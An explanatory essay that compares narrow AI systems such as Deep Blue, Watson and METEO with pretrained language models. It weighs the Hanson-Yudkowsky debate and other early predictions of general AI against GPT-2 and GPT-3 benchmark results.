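# One pretrained model for many domains: does it bear out earlier predictions of general AI?

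## Narrow AI, general AI and how one model is trained for many tasks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do. A narrow system does one such thing, or a small family of them, such as playing chess or translating weather bulletins. A general model is a single trained network that handles many domains without anyone rebuilding it for each. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are general in this sense, because one network translates, writes programs, composes verse and answers medical questions.

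Between about 1965 and 2014, when nearly all working AI was narrow, a few writers predicted that a single system would one day work across many domains. These classical theorists include the statistician I. J. Good, the AI researchers Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Today's models look like what they predicted. It is harder to judge how much credit the theorists deserve, because a model can acquire its range of abilities in more than one way and can work across many domains without being good at everything.

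### The narrow era

AI's founders wanted to build a thinking machine comparable to a person, as Wang recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction to the subject. After several ambitious projects failed to produce one, most researchers in the 1970s and 1980s turned to problems in a single domain, with a special-purpose solution for each.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was an extreme example of a system built for one task. Its designers built chess knowledge into the hardware. According to design slides from the chip conference Hot Chips, they wanted one chip to hold every evaluation term in the chess books, meaning every rule that scores some feature of a position. Each of 30 linked computers held 16 of these chips, and together they examined an average of 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue's search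 method, alpha-beta search, was general. It is a standard way of looking ahead through possible moves while skipping lines that cannot affect the choice. But the circuits that generated moves and scored positions worked only for chess, so IBM would have had to design new ones to make Deep Blue play draughts.

Watson, another IBM machine, beat two human champions in 2011 at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose clues are full of wordplay and cover almost any subject. Building it took almost four years and a team that grew to twenty-five people, according to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project. Watson ran many algorithms side by side, each with its own reliability score, and a statistical procedure combined the scores into an overall confidence level. Much of the progress came from studying mistakes. One clue concerned a 1918 newspaper headline in which the "end of" something warranted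 an exclamation point. An early version answered "a sentence" instead of World War I, so the team improved how Watson weighed dates.

Watson covered many subjects, but its only task was to turn a short clue into a short answer. IBM next wanted to use it in medicine. According to slides by a doctor who helped with the training, hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, Watson needed medical textbooks, journals and guidelines in a searchable form, and new components written specially for medicine. It also needed thousands of sample questions with correct answers, many from a quiz competition for doctors, to learn how much weight to give each component in the new domain. Even then, hospitals and companies each developed their own medical version with IBM rather than sharing one, as IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported in 2015, and engineers adjusted the underlying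 algorithms by hand when the answers were poor. The cancer version did not base its treatment recommendations on its own insights from the medical data, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

The difficulty of moving a narrow system to a new domain is clearest in translation, where one team tried it and kept records. METEO, a program from the University of Montreal, translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French. *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982) reports that the program received about 11,000 words a day and translated about 80% of them without human help. This was possible because forecasters use a small vocabulary and few sentence patterns. If a word was missing from its dictionary, METEO passed the whole sentence to a human translator.

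In 1976 the Canadian government's Translation Bureau asked the same group for a system to translate the maintenance manuals of a coastal patrol aircraft (Macklovitch, 1984). Although the languages were still English and French, the group had to create new programming languages for its linguistic rules, and its staff grew from seven to a peak of twenty (Isabelle and Bourbeau, *TAUM-AVIATION*, 1985). The prototype covered only hydraulics. An outside evaluator found that the system's translations cost 18.3 Canadian cents a word after human correction, compared with 14.5 for human translation, and the Bureau stopped the funding.

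Before the project ended, the group tried the hydraulics system on electronics manuals. Its grammar analysis worked at least as well as before, but its dictionary caused problems. The dictionary contained rules about what kinds of object each verb could take. Such rules are useful. For example, a rule that "drain" cannot take "plug" as its object lets the program parse "Remove dust cap and drain plug" as an instruction to remove two things. But the rules relied on knowledge of what the words referred to, and those written for hydraulics did more harm than good on electronics manuals.

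Later systems learned from examples instead of rules that experts wrote by hand, but they were still narrow. For two decades, much of the field trained each neural network for a single task, such as spotting cats in images or translating English into Swahili, according to Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers collected labelled examples of the task, trained a network to imitate them and tested it on more examples of the same kind. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues called the resulting systems "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Some groups had tried training one network on several tasks at once, but the two most ambitious attempts used only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and training goal. Radford and colleagues thought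 this approach might need hundreds or thousands of combinations, far more than people could easily make by hand.

### Making a general model

The solution was to find a single training task that already included the others, and predicting text turned out to be one.

Developers begin with pretraining. They gather an enormous and varied body of text, including web pages, books and program code, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the tokens so far and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, describes this as the most widely used task for training on unlabelled text. Multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens together and the product is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, as *Large (Vision) Language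 Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) sets out. Training tries to make the real text as probable as possible, which is the same as making the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Each term penalizes the model for giving the real next token too low a probability.

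The sentence "Cows eat grass." has four tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. Suppose the network gives "eat" a probability of 0.10 after "Cows", "grass" 0.50 after "Cows eat", and the full stop 0.80 after "Cows eat grass". With natural logarithms, the penalties are 2.30, 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 1.07. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) would affect the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the probability of "grass" later rises to 0.80, the loss on this sentence drops to 0.92. The loss cannot reach zero across all text, because other verbs, such as "sleep" or "moo", can also follow "Cows".

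To put more probability on "grass", the network has to encode something about what cows eat. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives other examples in *Some intuitions about large language models*: predicting the next word after "The capital of Denmark is" requires a fact, after "The word for 'pretty' in Spanish is" a translation, and predicting the number after "3 + 8 + 4 =" requires arithmetic. Wei describes the overall loss as a weighted sum of the losses on a huge number of such small tasks. Nobody has to list the tasks, because they are already in the text that people have written about all kinds of things they do.

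Radford and colleagues put the point more formally. A system for one task learns $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, the probability of an output given an input. A general system has to learn $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, where the task can be written as text, such as "translate to French". Ordinary web pages contain demonstrations in roughly this form. One page in their training data followed the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" with an English translation. A model that predicted all text as well as possible would also predict such translations as well as possible, so in principle it would need no separate training for translation.

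Learning tasks by predicting text works in principle, but real networks stop well short of the best possible prediction. In preliminary experiments on a simplified version of the problem, Radford and colleagues found that learning this way was much slower than training directly on the task. The objective also rewards predicting false statements, since people write many of them. A task that seldom appears in the text contributes almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to improve the network's performance on it.

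A freshly pretrained model continues text, which doesn't always produce a helpful answer. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions exist on the web. Developers address this with post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings in which people or other models judge one answer better than another. For mathematics and programming, they can also let the model attempt many problems and reinforce whatever leads to answers that pass an automatic check. A model that became good at programming by practising on huge numbers of programming problems is a less clear example of one general method at work than a model that acquired the skill from pretraining.

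After training, users direct the model with a prompt, the text it continues. The prompt may contain an instruction or a few worked examples, such as three film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", and a fourth left unmarked for the model to label. Learning a task from the prompt in this way, without any change to the network's weights, is called in-context learning.

Researchers have disputed whether models really learn from the examples in a prompt. Wei describes an experiment in which GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, did almost as well when the examples had random labels, which suggests that it got only the format and the possible answers from them. A harder test swapped the labels, so that "positive" stood for a bad review. Small models kept using the labels' usual meanings, but large ones, including Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, followed the swapped labels, so at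 least the large models were taking the rule from the prompt.

Developers can also connect a model to tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and an ordinary program runs the search, calculation or code and adds the result to the text that the model continues. This widens what the whole system can do, but makes it harder to tell which abilities are the model's own. For example, a language model that consults a chess engine will play superb chess, but the skill comes from the engine.

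### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many domains a system can work in, and depth is how well it performs in each. The table gives scores out of 100 for three imaginary systems.

| Task | Narrow system | Even generalist | Uneven generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| Programming | 0 | 60 | 95 |
| Medical questions | 0 | 60 | 85 |
| Chess | 99 | 60 | 20 |
| An unfamiliar game | 0 | 60 | 10 |
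| Average | 20 | 60 | 60 |

The two generalists have the same average score, but which one is broader depends on the score required to count as working in a domain. If the threshold is 10, both cover all five domains. At 50, the even generalist still covers five and the uneven one covers three. At 70, the even generalist covers none and the uneven one still covers three. Anyone who calls a system general assumes such a threshold, usually without stating it.

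The last column shows uneven depth, or jaggedness, which means strong performance on some tasks and weak performance on others that people find no harder. The way models learn gives some reason to expect this. Wei points out that a model does not improve at every task together as its overall loss falls. Its grammar may already be near perfect when its arithmetic is only starting to improve. Across about 200 test tasks, performance improved smoothly with model size on some, improved abruptly on others, and did not change on the rest.

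A table of scores also doesn't show how a system achieved them. Wang distinguishes several meanings of "general". In one sense, a general system can solve the problems that people can solve. In another, which Wang and Goertzel put forward in 2007, it has the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". A model might meet the first standard because its training text happened to cover everything on the test, but fail the second because it cannot learn a domain that the text left out.

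### When a prediction counts as borne out

A prediction counts as borne out only if its author stated it beforehand, a serious rival denied it, and it came true for the reason the author gave. Mere resemblance between an old forecast and a new machine is weak evidence because it is easy to find.

A prediction needs to have been stated before the outcome because people remember vague remarks as more precise than they were. There also needs to be a competing prediction because some forecasts carry no risk of being wrong. Anyone in 1990 could have predicted faster computers without special insight. If informed people saw the same evidence and expected something else, we can use the outcome to judge who understood the matter better.

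The reason behind a prediction is the hardest part to get right. Someone might have predicted in 1990 that one program would eventually do a thousand jobs because engineers would join a thousand narrow systems together. One program now does a great many jobs, but it is a network trained to predict text, not a collection of narrow systems. The forecaster would have been right about the outcome but wrong about the mechanism, so it would be unwise to rely on their next forecast. Checking the reason matters in practice because the classical theorists drew many other conclusions from their picture of intelligence, including warnings about its dangers. Their success in predicting generality supports those conclusions only to the extent that the picture itself was right.

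A forecast of general AI can be partly right because such forecasts combine several claims. Someone may predict that one system will work across many domains, that this breadth will come more from a general learning method than from accumulated knowledge, and that the system will learn tasks its makers never prepared it for. Any of these can be true without the others. The claim about the source of the breadth can also be partly right, since a model's range might come from both a general learning method and the large amount of human writing it learned from, in proportions that nobody has measured well.

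The same flexibility makes the verdict easy to abuse. If a forecaster's admirers can ignore whatever failed, they can call any forecast partly true. A partial verdict is useful only if it specifies which parts of the forecast were right and which were wrong, and gives the most weight to the parts that the forecaster's own argument depended on.

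## What was predicted: Yudkowsky, Hanson and others, 1965 to 2019

The writings of the classical theorists contain four separate claims about generality:

- The breadth claim is that one system will work across many domains.
- The source claim is that this breadth will come from a general learning method more than from accumulated content.
- The bundling claim is that human-level skill in a demanding job will come only with the ability to learn many other jobs.
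- The new-task claim is that a general system will learn domains its makers did not prepare it for.

Few of the theorists made all four. Some only defined general intelligence, and the most detailed argument about where it would come from came up in a debate on another subject.

### Early definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones. This argument only requires a machine that is good at designing machines, so it hardly depends on the machine surpassing people at everything else. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

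Legg and Hutter gave generality a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it like this:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The agent's intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in $E$.

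Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits and therefore weights of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. A specialist that earns all of the reward in the simplest environment and none in the others scores 0.25. An agent that earns 70% of the reward in all three scores 0.31, but one that earns 50% in all three scores only 0.22. The measure rewards breadth, but a specialist can still outscore a generalist if it does well enough in the environments with the most weight.

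Nobody can calculate the real score, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. But Hutter had already described an ideal agent, AIXI, that would get the highest possible score. AIXI starts with no knowledge of any particular domain. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected reward. It would need unlimited computing power. AIXI is the purest form of the source claim that, with enough computation, a general learning method could produce breadth without any stored content. The later disputes were about how much content a learner needs when its computing power is limited.

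Goertzel proposed the "core AGI hypothesis" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) in a 2014 survey of the field. It holds that building systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalize is qualitatively different from building narrow ones. If so, researchers should not expect to reach general AI by gradually improving a chess program or a translator. Goertzel himself planned to design a system in which several kinds of memory and learning support one another. The hypothesis is hard to test because "qualitatively different" has no agreed measure. Reaching general AI by gradually extending a narrow method would count against it, but Goertzel's supporters could reply that the method had become qualitatively different in the process.

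Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide audience. It defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom also wrote that a general system would need the capacity to learn as part of its core design, not as a later addition. This is a mild version of the source claim, since it treats learning as essential but doesn't say that learning matters more than content.

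### Architecture and content

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, opposed the stronger version. He and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog in 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. The 2013 book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their posts, a transcript of the in-person debate and some later essays. They mainly disagreed about whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. The answer depended on what makes a mind capable across many tasks, so they ended up defending rival theories of generality.

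Hanson defined a system's architecture as its most important and least modular features, and its content as its small modular features. He compared minds to cities. New York has badly placed roads and subways, but few people would move to a better-planned city built in the desert. New York is valuable because it contains many people doing many specific things. Hanson thought a mind is likewise powerful because it has "lots of good, powerful stuff in it", such as facts, routines and strategies.

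Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, a machine whose design lets it do a certain job. His main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have almost the same brain areas, and they separated only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. Yet only humans do science, and their advantage extends to every branch of it. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in design had produced a huge change in ability across many domains, and he guessed that AI researchers needed about ten more major insights.

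Hanson attributed the same facts to culture. Language let humans pass on discoveries, so their knowledge accumulated over generations. Culture brings little benefit until a species is good enough at sharing knowledge, and humans were the first to pass that threshold. On this account, the decisive change made groups better at storing content, and individuals didn't need a much better general learning method. The history of the two species can't show which theory is right, because both predict that a small biological change would have large effects.

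They also disagreed about what human intelligence tests show. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and Yudkowsky took this as weak evidence for a general ability. Hanson replied that the correlation could have other causes. For example, people who are clever in one way may tend to have children with people who are clever in another. He added that employees are useful largely because they have learned a particular job. Yudkowsky answered that a firm first needs smart people whom it can teach, and that Jane Street would probably slip in the rankings if it hired people with IQs thirty points lower.

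Both men expected a general AI to take in what people already know. Hanson said a machine alone in a basement would stay far behind humanity unless it could somehow inherit the contents of human heads. Yudkowsky expected his AI to read the Internet. They disagreed about what had to come first. Yudkowsky thought a few insights would produce a machine able to understand what it read, and that absorbing human knowledge would then be quick. Hanson thought a machine would learn quickly only once it already knew a lot.

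A pretrained language model partly fits both views, since it combines a general learning rule with an enormous store of human writing.

Yudkowsky did not expect the learning method to be a neural network, though. In a December 2008 post, he recalled someone asking whether he was using neural networks in his AI work. His answer was "I think emphatically not." He then listed five proposals that let people believe they could build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural-network algorithm on it. He granted that two of the others, copying a brain in detail and evolving one on a gigantic computer, would eventually work, but he did not say this of the neural-network plan.

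He also gave computing power a minor role. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson wrote in a 2011 summary that future machines would owe their broad abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources". This describes how developers train language models much better than Yudkowsky's view does.

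### Cyc

However, Cyc, Hanson's favourite example of content, did badly. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat started the project in the 1980s to have people enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand as logical statements. Lenat had previously written Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules but soon stopped improving, and he concluded that it had too little knowledge. The plan for Cyc was to enter facts until the system had enough knowledge to read and learn for itself.

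Hanson found this plausible and praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained hardly any knowledge. He proposed testing an AI by replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as before, because its skill didn't depend on English names. Cyc might still be able to count, but its symbol for "Paris" would have no connection to any city. Hanson objected that the same replacement would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it was a poor test of knowledge.

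By 2011 Yudkowsky was saying that each passing year was a little more evidence against Cyc. Hanson answered that Cyc might still have too little content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Yudkowsky on this point, and it's hard to disagree, since language models don't need to import anything from Cyc.

But Cyc's failure is evidence only against writing out facts by hand in logical form. Content in another form might still matter a great deal. According to the same review, Google's paper on its language model PaLM 2 lists 18 authors for the data, more than it lists for the architecture.

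### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

The argument resumed in October 2017, when the AI lab DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from games played by human experts, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. It became superhuman in three days and was stronger than every earlier version. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two.

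In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for the importance of architecture. People had spent centuries developing Go openings and tactics, and the program got better when its makers discarded them. Yudkowsky argued that if Hanson were right, a strong Go program should have needed accumulated knowledge and many specialized components from different companies. He granted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". But he thought that if a program without humans' general ability could already manage without human knowledge, one with that ability should not need to accumulate knowledge slowly, one domain at a time.

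According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson replied that this was very little evidence, because his theory had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. Two years later he discussed AlphaGo in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He said that people in the 1960s thought a machine able to play chess could do anything, and that experienced researchers can list the simplifying assumptions that made AlphaGo's problem easier.

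Go makes learning easy because its rules are exact, both players can see the whole board, and a computer can play millions of games against itself and know who won each one. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that Go may be a closed system, but humans still took centuries to learn to play it well. He challenged his opponents to say openly that they assume the wider world contains essential facts that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly.

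The challenge is fair, but AlphaGo Zero could not settle it. No simulator can check whether a patient recovered or whether a translation reads naturally, so in those domains human records are the obvious source to learn from. Even among games, DeepMind's later program for *StarCraft II*, in which players can't see everything their opponent does, needed human games to get started. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can do without human content where it can practice easily and be scored exactly, but it was not evidence about breadth, because the trained network could only play Go.

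### Many tools and many services

In the 2019 interview Hanson still held that the key to intelligence is "having many not-fully-general tools". He argued that most of the value in industry, education and biology comes from many specific tools and only a little from the most general ones, and he saw no reason why intelligence should be different. He suggested that people who expect a few simple principles are thinking of academic geniuses such as the mathematician John von Neumann, whose work seems to come from a handful of powerful abilities. Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least another century. He said that a single innovation that made a big difference to a system's performance could change his mind, as could evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

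The engineer Eric Drexler reached a similar forecast by different reasoning in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others would help developers create new services. Together they could do everything people expect of a general AI, though no single system would do it all. Drexler argued that developers could get the benefits of a single general system without building one, not that such a system was impossible.

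Two details of Drexler's forecast make it harder to score. He accepted that one service might need broad knowledge, since a good translator has to know something about whatever the text discusses. He also distinguished the ability to learn from competence at a task, since a child can learn quickly but know very little, and an expert can be highly competent without learning anything new. A network that has knowledge of thousands of subjects would fit parts of his forecast if its makers sold it as separate services, even though they trained it only once.

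### How clear the four claims were

The table shows who took each side and what result would have counted against the claim.

| Claim | Held by | Denied or doubted by | What would have refuted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Good, Goertzel, Yudkowsky, Bostrom | Hanson and Drexler, who expected many separate AIs | AI does most human work, but no single system covers more than a few domains |
| Source | Yudkowsky; Bostrom in a milder form | Hanson, Lenat | Every new domain needs its own store of knowledge, however good the learning method |
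| Bundling | Yudkowsky | Hanson, as Yudkowsky understood him; Drexler | A system does research as well as a human biologist but cannot learn other jobs |
| New-task | Legg and Hutter, Goertzel, Yudkowsky | Hanson | A broad system fails in domains its training left out, even when it has a chance to learn them |

The claim about breadth is the clearest, though Good and Bostrom mostly put it in definitions, which cannot turn out false. Yudkowsky came closest to a forecast, because he described a rival outcome and said he did not expect it. That outcome was many AIs, each with human-level skill and common sense in its own domain, and none more competent overall than a person. He offered this as his best guess at Hanson's view and warned that he might have got it wrong. Drexler's forecast is useful here because he stated it himself.

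The original claim is much vaguer. When Yudkowsky attributed a mind's power to its architecture, Hanson replied that an architecture made of a million little pieces really counts as content. Yudkowsky also changed his estimate of how many insights were needed during the 2011 debate, from about ten to "one or two".

Yudkowsky later cited GPT-3 as a sign that he had been right, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no unambiguous forecast in the debate that simple architectures would generalize across domains. Predicting that AI needs only a few more insights is different, because a system that needs few insights can still be complicated. The review's example is a rocket, which takes only a few insights to steer. A fair test would change the architecture while keeping the training data the same, then change the data while keeping the architecture the same, and compare how much breadth was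 lost each time.

Yudkowsky stated the bundling claim more precisely. He doubted that anyone could replace a human biology researcher "without also having something that would be able to learn many different jobs". He compared a system that could do only the biologist's job to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He argued that the human brain has many specialized parts that pass information to one another, and that each human skill is the product of all of them. He applied the claim to work that requires long-range planning, new hypotheses, very abstract ideas or knowledge from several domains.

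He made an exception for machines like Deep Blue, which he said play chess "in an inhuman, specialized way". The exception was sensible in 2008, eleven years after Deep Blue's victory, but it makes his claim hard to disprove. If a narrow system ever did good biology research, someone could say that it had done so in an inhuman way. People who thought in the 1960s that chess required general intelligence could have defended their prediction the same way. The bundling claim is only worth testing if we decide in advance which jobs it covers and judge a system by its results.

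The new-task claim received the least argument. Legg and Hutter built it into their measure, which includes environments that nobody prepared the agent for, and Yudkowsky assumed it when he wrote about learning many different jobs. Hanson doubted that a machine could be "smart in the abstract" without being smart about anything in particular. The claim is difficult to test today because it is hard to decide what counts as a new task for a system that has already been trained on text about nearly everything, a problem none of them had to face.

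### Whether the theorists expected uneven abilities

At least some of the theorists did not expect a general AI to be equally good at everything, so the uneven depth of today's models does not by itself count against them. In 2011 an audience member asked whether an artificial brain might at first run much more slowly than a human one. Yudkowsky replied that he hoped to build something so unlike a brain that no single comparison of speed would make sense. It would do arithmetic immensely faster than a person, but perhaps be "doing basic scientific research a bit slower". Eventually it would be faster at everything, "but possibly not the first time you boot up the code".

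Yudkowsky did predict uneven ability, but the prediction was modest. Computers were already far better at arithmetic than at research, so it was natural to expect an early AI to be uneven in the same way. He did not say that a system might solve hard problems and then fail at something most people find easy.

In 2008 he had described a possible AI that "performs a number of tasks very well" but can't improve its own design, and that advances because its programmers keep working on it. This fairly describes the early large language models. But he considered this outcome less likely than the alternatives and said it would count against him to some degree.

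Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that would give an AI great power, including strategic planning, hacking, social manipulation and technological research. He thought it was unclear whether a system could have some of these for long without acquiring the rest.

Hanson was the most sceptical that abilities would rise together. In 2008 he asked whether a single "smarts" parameter could summarize what different AIs can do. If intelligence consists of many separate tools, a system will be strong where it has good tools and weak where it doesn't, and there is no reason to expect the weak spots to disappear on their own. Yudkowsky's theory also allows for weak spots, but it implies they should shrink as the system gets better at learning in general.

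## GPT-2 and GPT-3: one text predictor, many tasks

In 2019, the year Drexler forecast a growing collection of separate services, OpenAI tested whether a single network could do many language tasks without special training for any of them. The network, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights. To get varied, readable text, Radford and colleagues collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links that other users had rated well. This gave them about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

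They then tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", meaning that they conveyed each task only through the prompt, without adjusting the model's weights. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after a news article, because people on the Internet write this ("too long; didn't read") before a summary. To get a translation, they wrote several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, then a final English sentence followed only by an equals sign.

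GPT-2 did best at reading comprehension. On a test where people ask a series of questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, matching or beating three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 example questions. People score about 89. Some of its success came from shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. Its summaries were barely better than three random sentences from the article. It also correctly answered only 4.1% of the factual questions in a set called Natural Questions. Radford, who considered himself good at trivia, tried 100 of them and got 14 right, while systems that could look things up in documents answered 30% to 50% correctly.

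GPT-2's translations were poor, but surprising given how little French it had been trained on. Researchers often score translation with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the output's wording overlaps with a human translation. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. From English into French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. Radford and colleagues had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training text, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than similar research normally used.

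Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2 "far from use-able" for practical applications. But they had also trained three smaller versions, and scores on most tasks rose steadily with size. That gave OpenAI a reason to build a much bigger model.

### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had almost the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many weights, 175 billion. Most of its training text came from a crawl of the web, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. The team added books, Wikipedia and a larger version of the Reddit collection. About 93% of the words were English. The training task was still to predict the next token.

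At the time, the usual way to get good results on a language task was to take a pretrained model and retrain it on thousands of labelled examples of that task, which is called fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues did no fine-tuning. They tested GPT-3 in three ways:

- Zero-shot: the prompt contains an instruction but no examples.
- One-shot: the prompt contains an instruction and one example.
- Few-shot: the prompt contains as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100.

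One few-shot test used words whose last few letters had been moved to the front. A short prompt of this form looks like this:

```
lyinevitab = inevitably
dengar = garden
ketmar = market
dayyester =
```

The correct continuation is "yesterday". Brown and colleagues chose tasks like this because web pages are unlikely to contain them. GPT-3 solved about 4% of these puzzles with only an instruction, 22% with one example and 38% with 100 examples. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to do a new task from a few examples.

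### Scores against specialised models

The table compares both models with the best specialised systems Brown and colleagues found. GPT-3's scores are few-shot. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match those of a correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
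| English to Romanian (BLEU) | not tested | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| TriviaQA: trivia questions (%) | not tested | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions: factual questions (%) | 4.1 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| CoQA: conversation about a passage (F1) | 55 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC: dialogue between student and teacher (F1) | not tested | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE: high-school English exams (%) | not tested | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| WiC: does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? (%) | not tested | 49.4 | 76.1 |

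The TriviaQA result is the most impressive, because the specialised system had been fine-tuned on such questions and could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 could use only what was stored in its weights. The win on French to English is less convincing, because Brown and colleagues suspected that better specialised systems existed.

GPT-3's weak scores follow a pattern. It translated into English much better than out of it, as one would expect from its training text. It also did badly when it had to compare two pieces of text. On WiC, it did no better than guessing, even after Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the prompt. ANLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, using examples chosen to fool language models. Smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and the full-size model scored only partway between chance and the best specialised system.

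In arithmetic tests, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions, but only about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones. A pocket calculator, the specialised system for this task, gets them all right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a 1, also looked like those of someone working out the sum.

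GPT-3's abilities were already uneven in 2020. It could solve some anagrams, but it almost never restored a word spelled backwards, which most people would find easier. One likely reason is that GPT-3 receives text as tokens and has no direct access to the letters.

### Learning a task or recognizing it

Researchers dispute whether models learn from the examples in a prompt or only use them to identify which task the user wants. The same dispute applies to these scores, and Brown and colleagues left it open.

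In one of their own results, the examples seem to have done that. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 often gave a word that could continue the sentence but not end it. Brown and colleagues rewrote the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and put solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples, 73% with one and 86% with many. One example was apparently not enough to make the format clear.

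The blogger nost (2021) argued in *larger language models may disappoint you* that this ambiguity affects the whole comparison between large and small models, because a larger model may be better at the task or just better at guessing what the prompt's author wants. The post also compared GPT-3 with a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller, which did about as well on most tasks. So either the prompts hid most of GPT-3's ability, or making the model so much larger had added surprisingly little.

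The comparison is fair on depth. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 and BERT-Large 69.0. But BERT-Large was trained on about 125,000 labelled examples, while GPT-3 was given 32 examples of each task in its prompt and its weights never changed. GPT-3 was hardly better than a set of specialist models, but it handled all the tasks as a single model. After learning that researchers had found a way to optimize prompts automatically, nost later withdrew the claim that nobody knew what GPT models could do with better methods.

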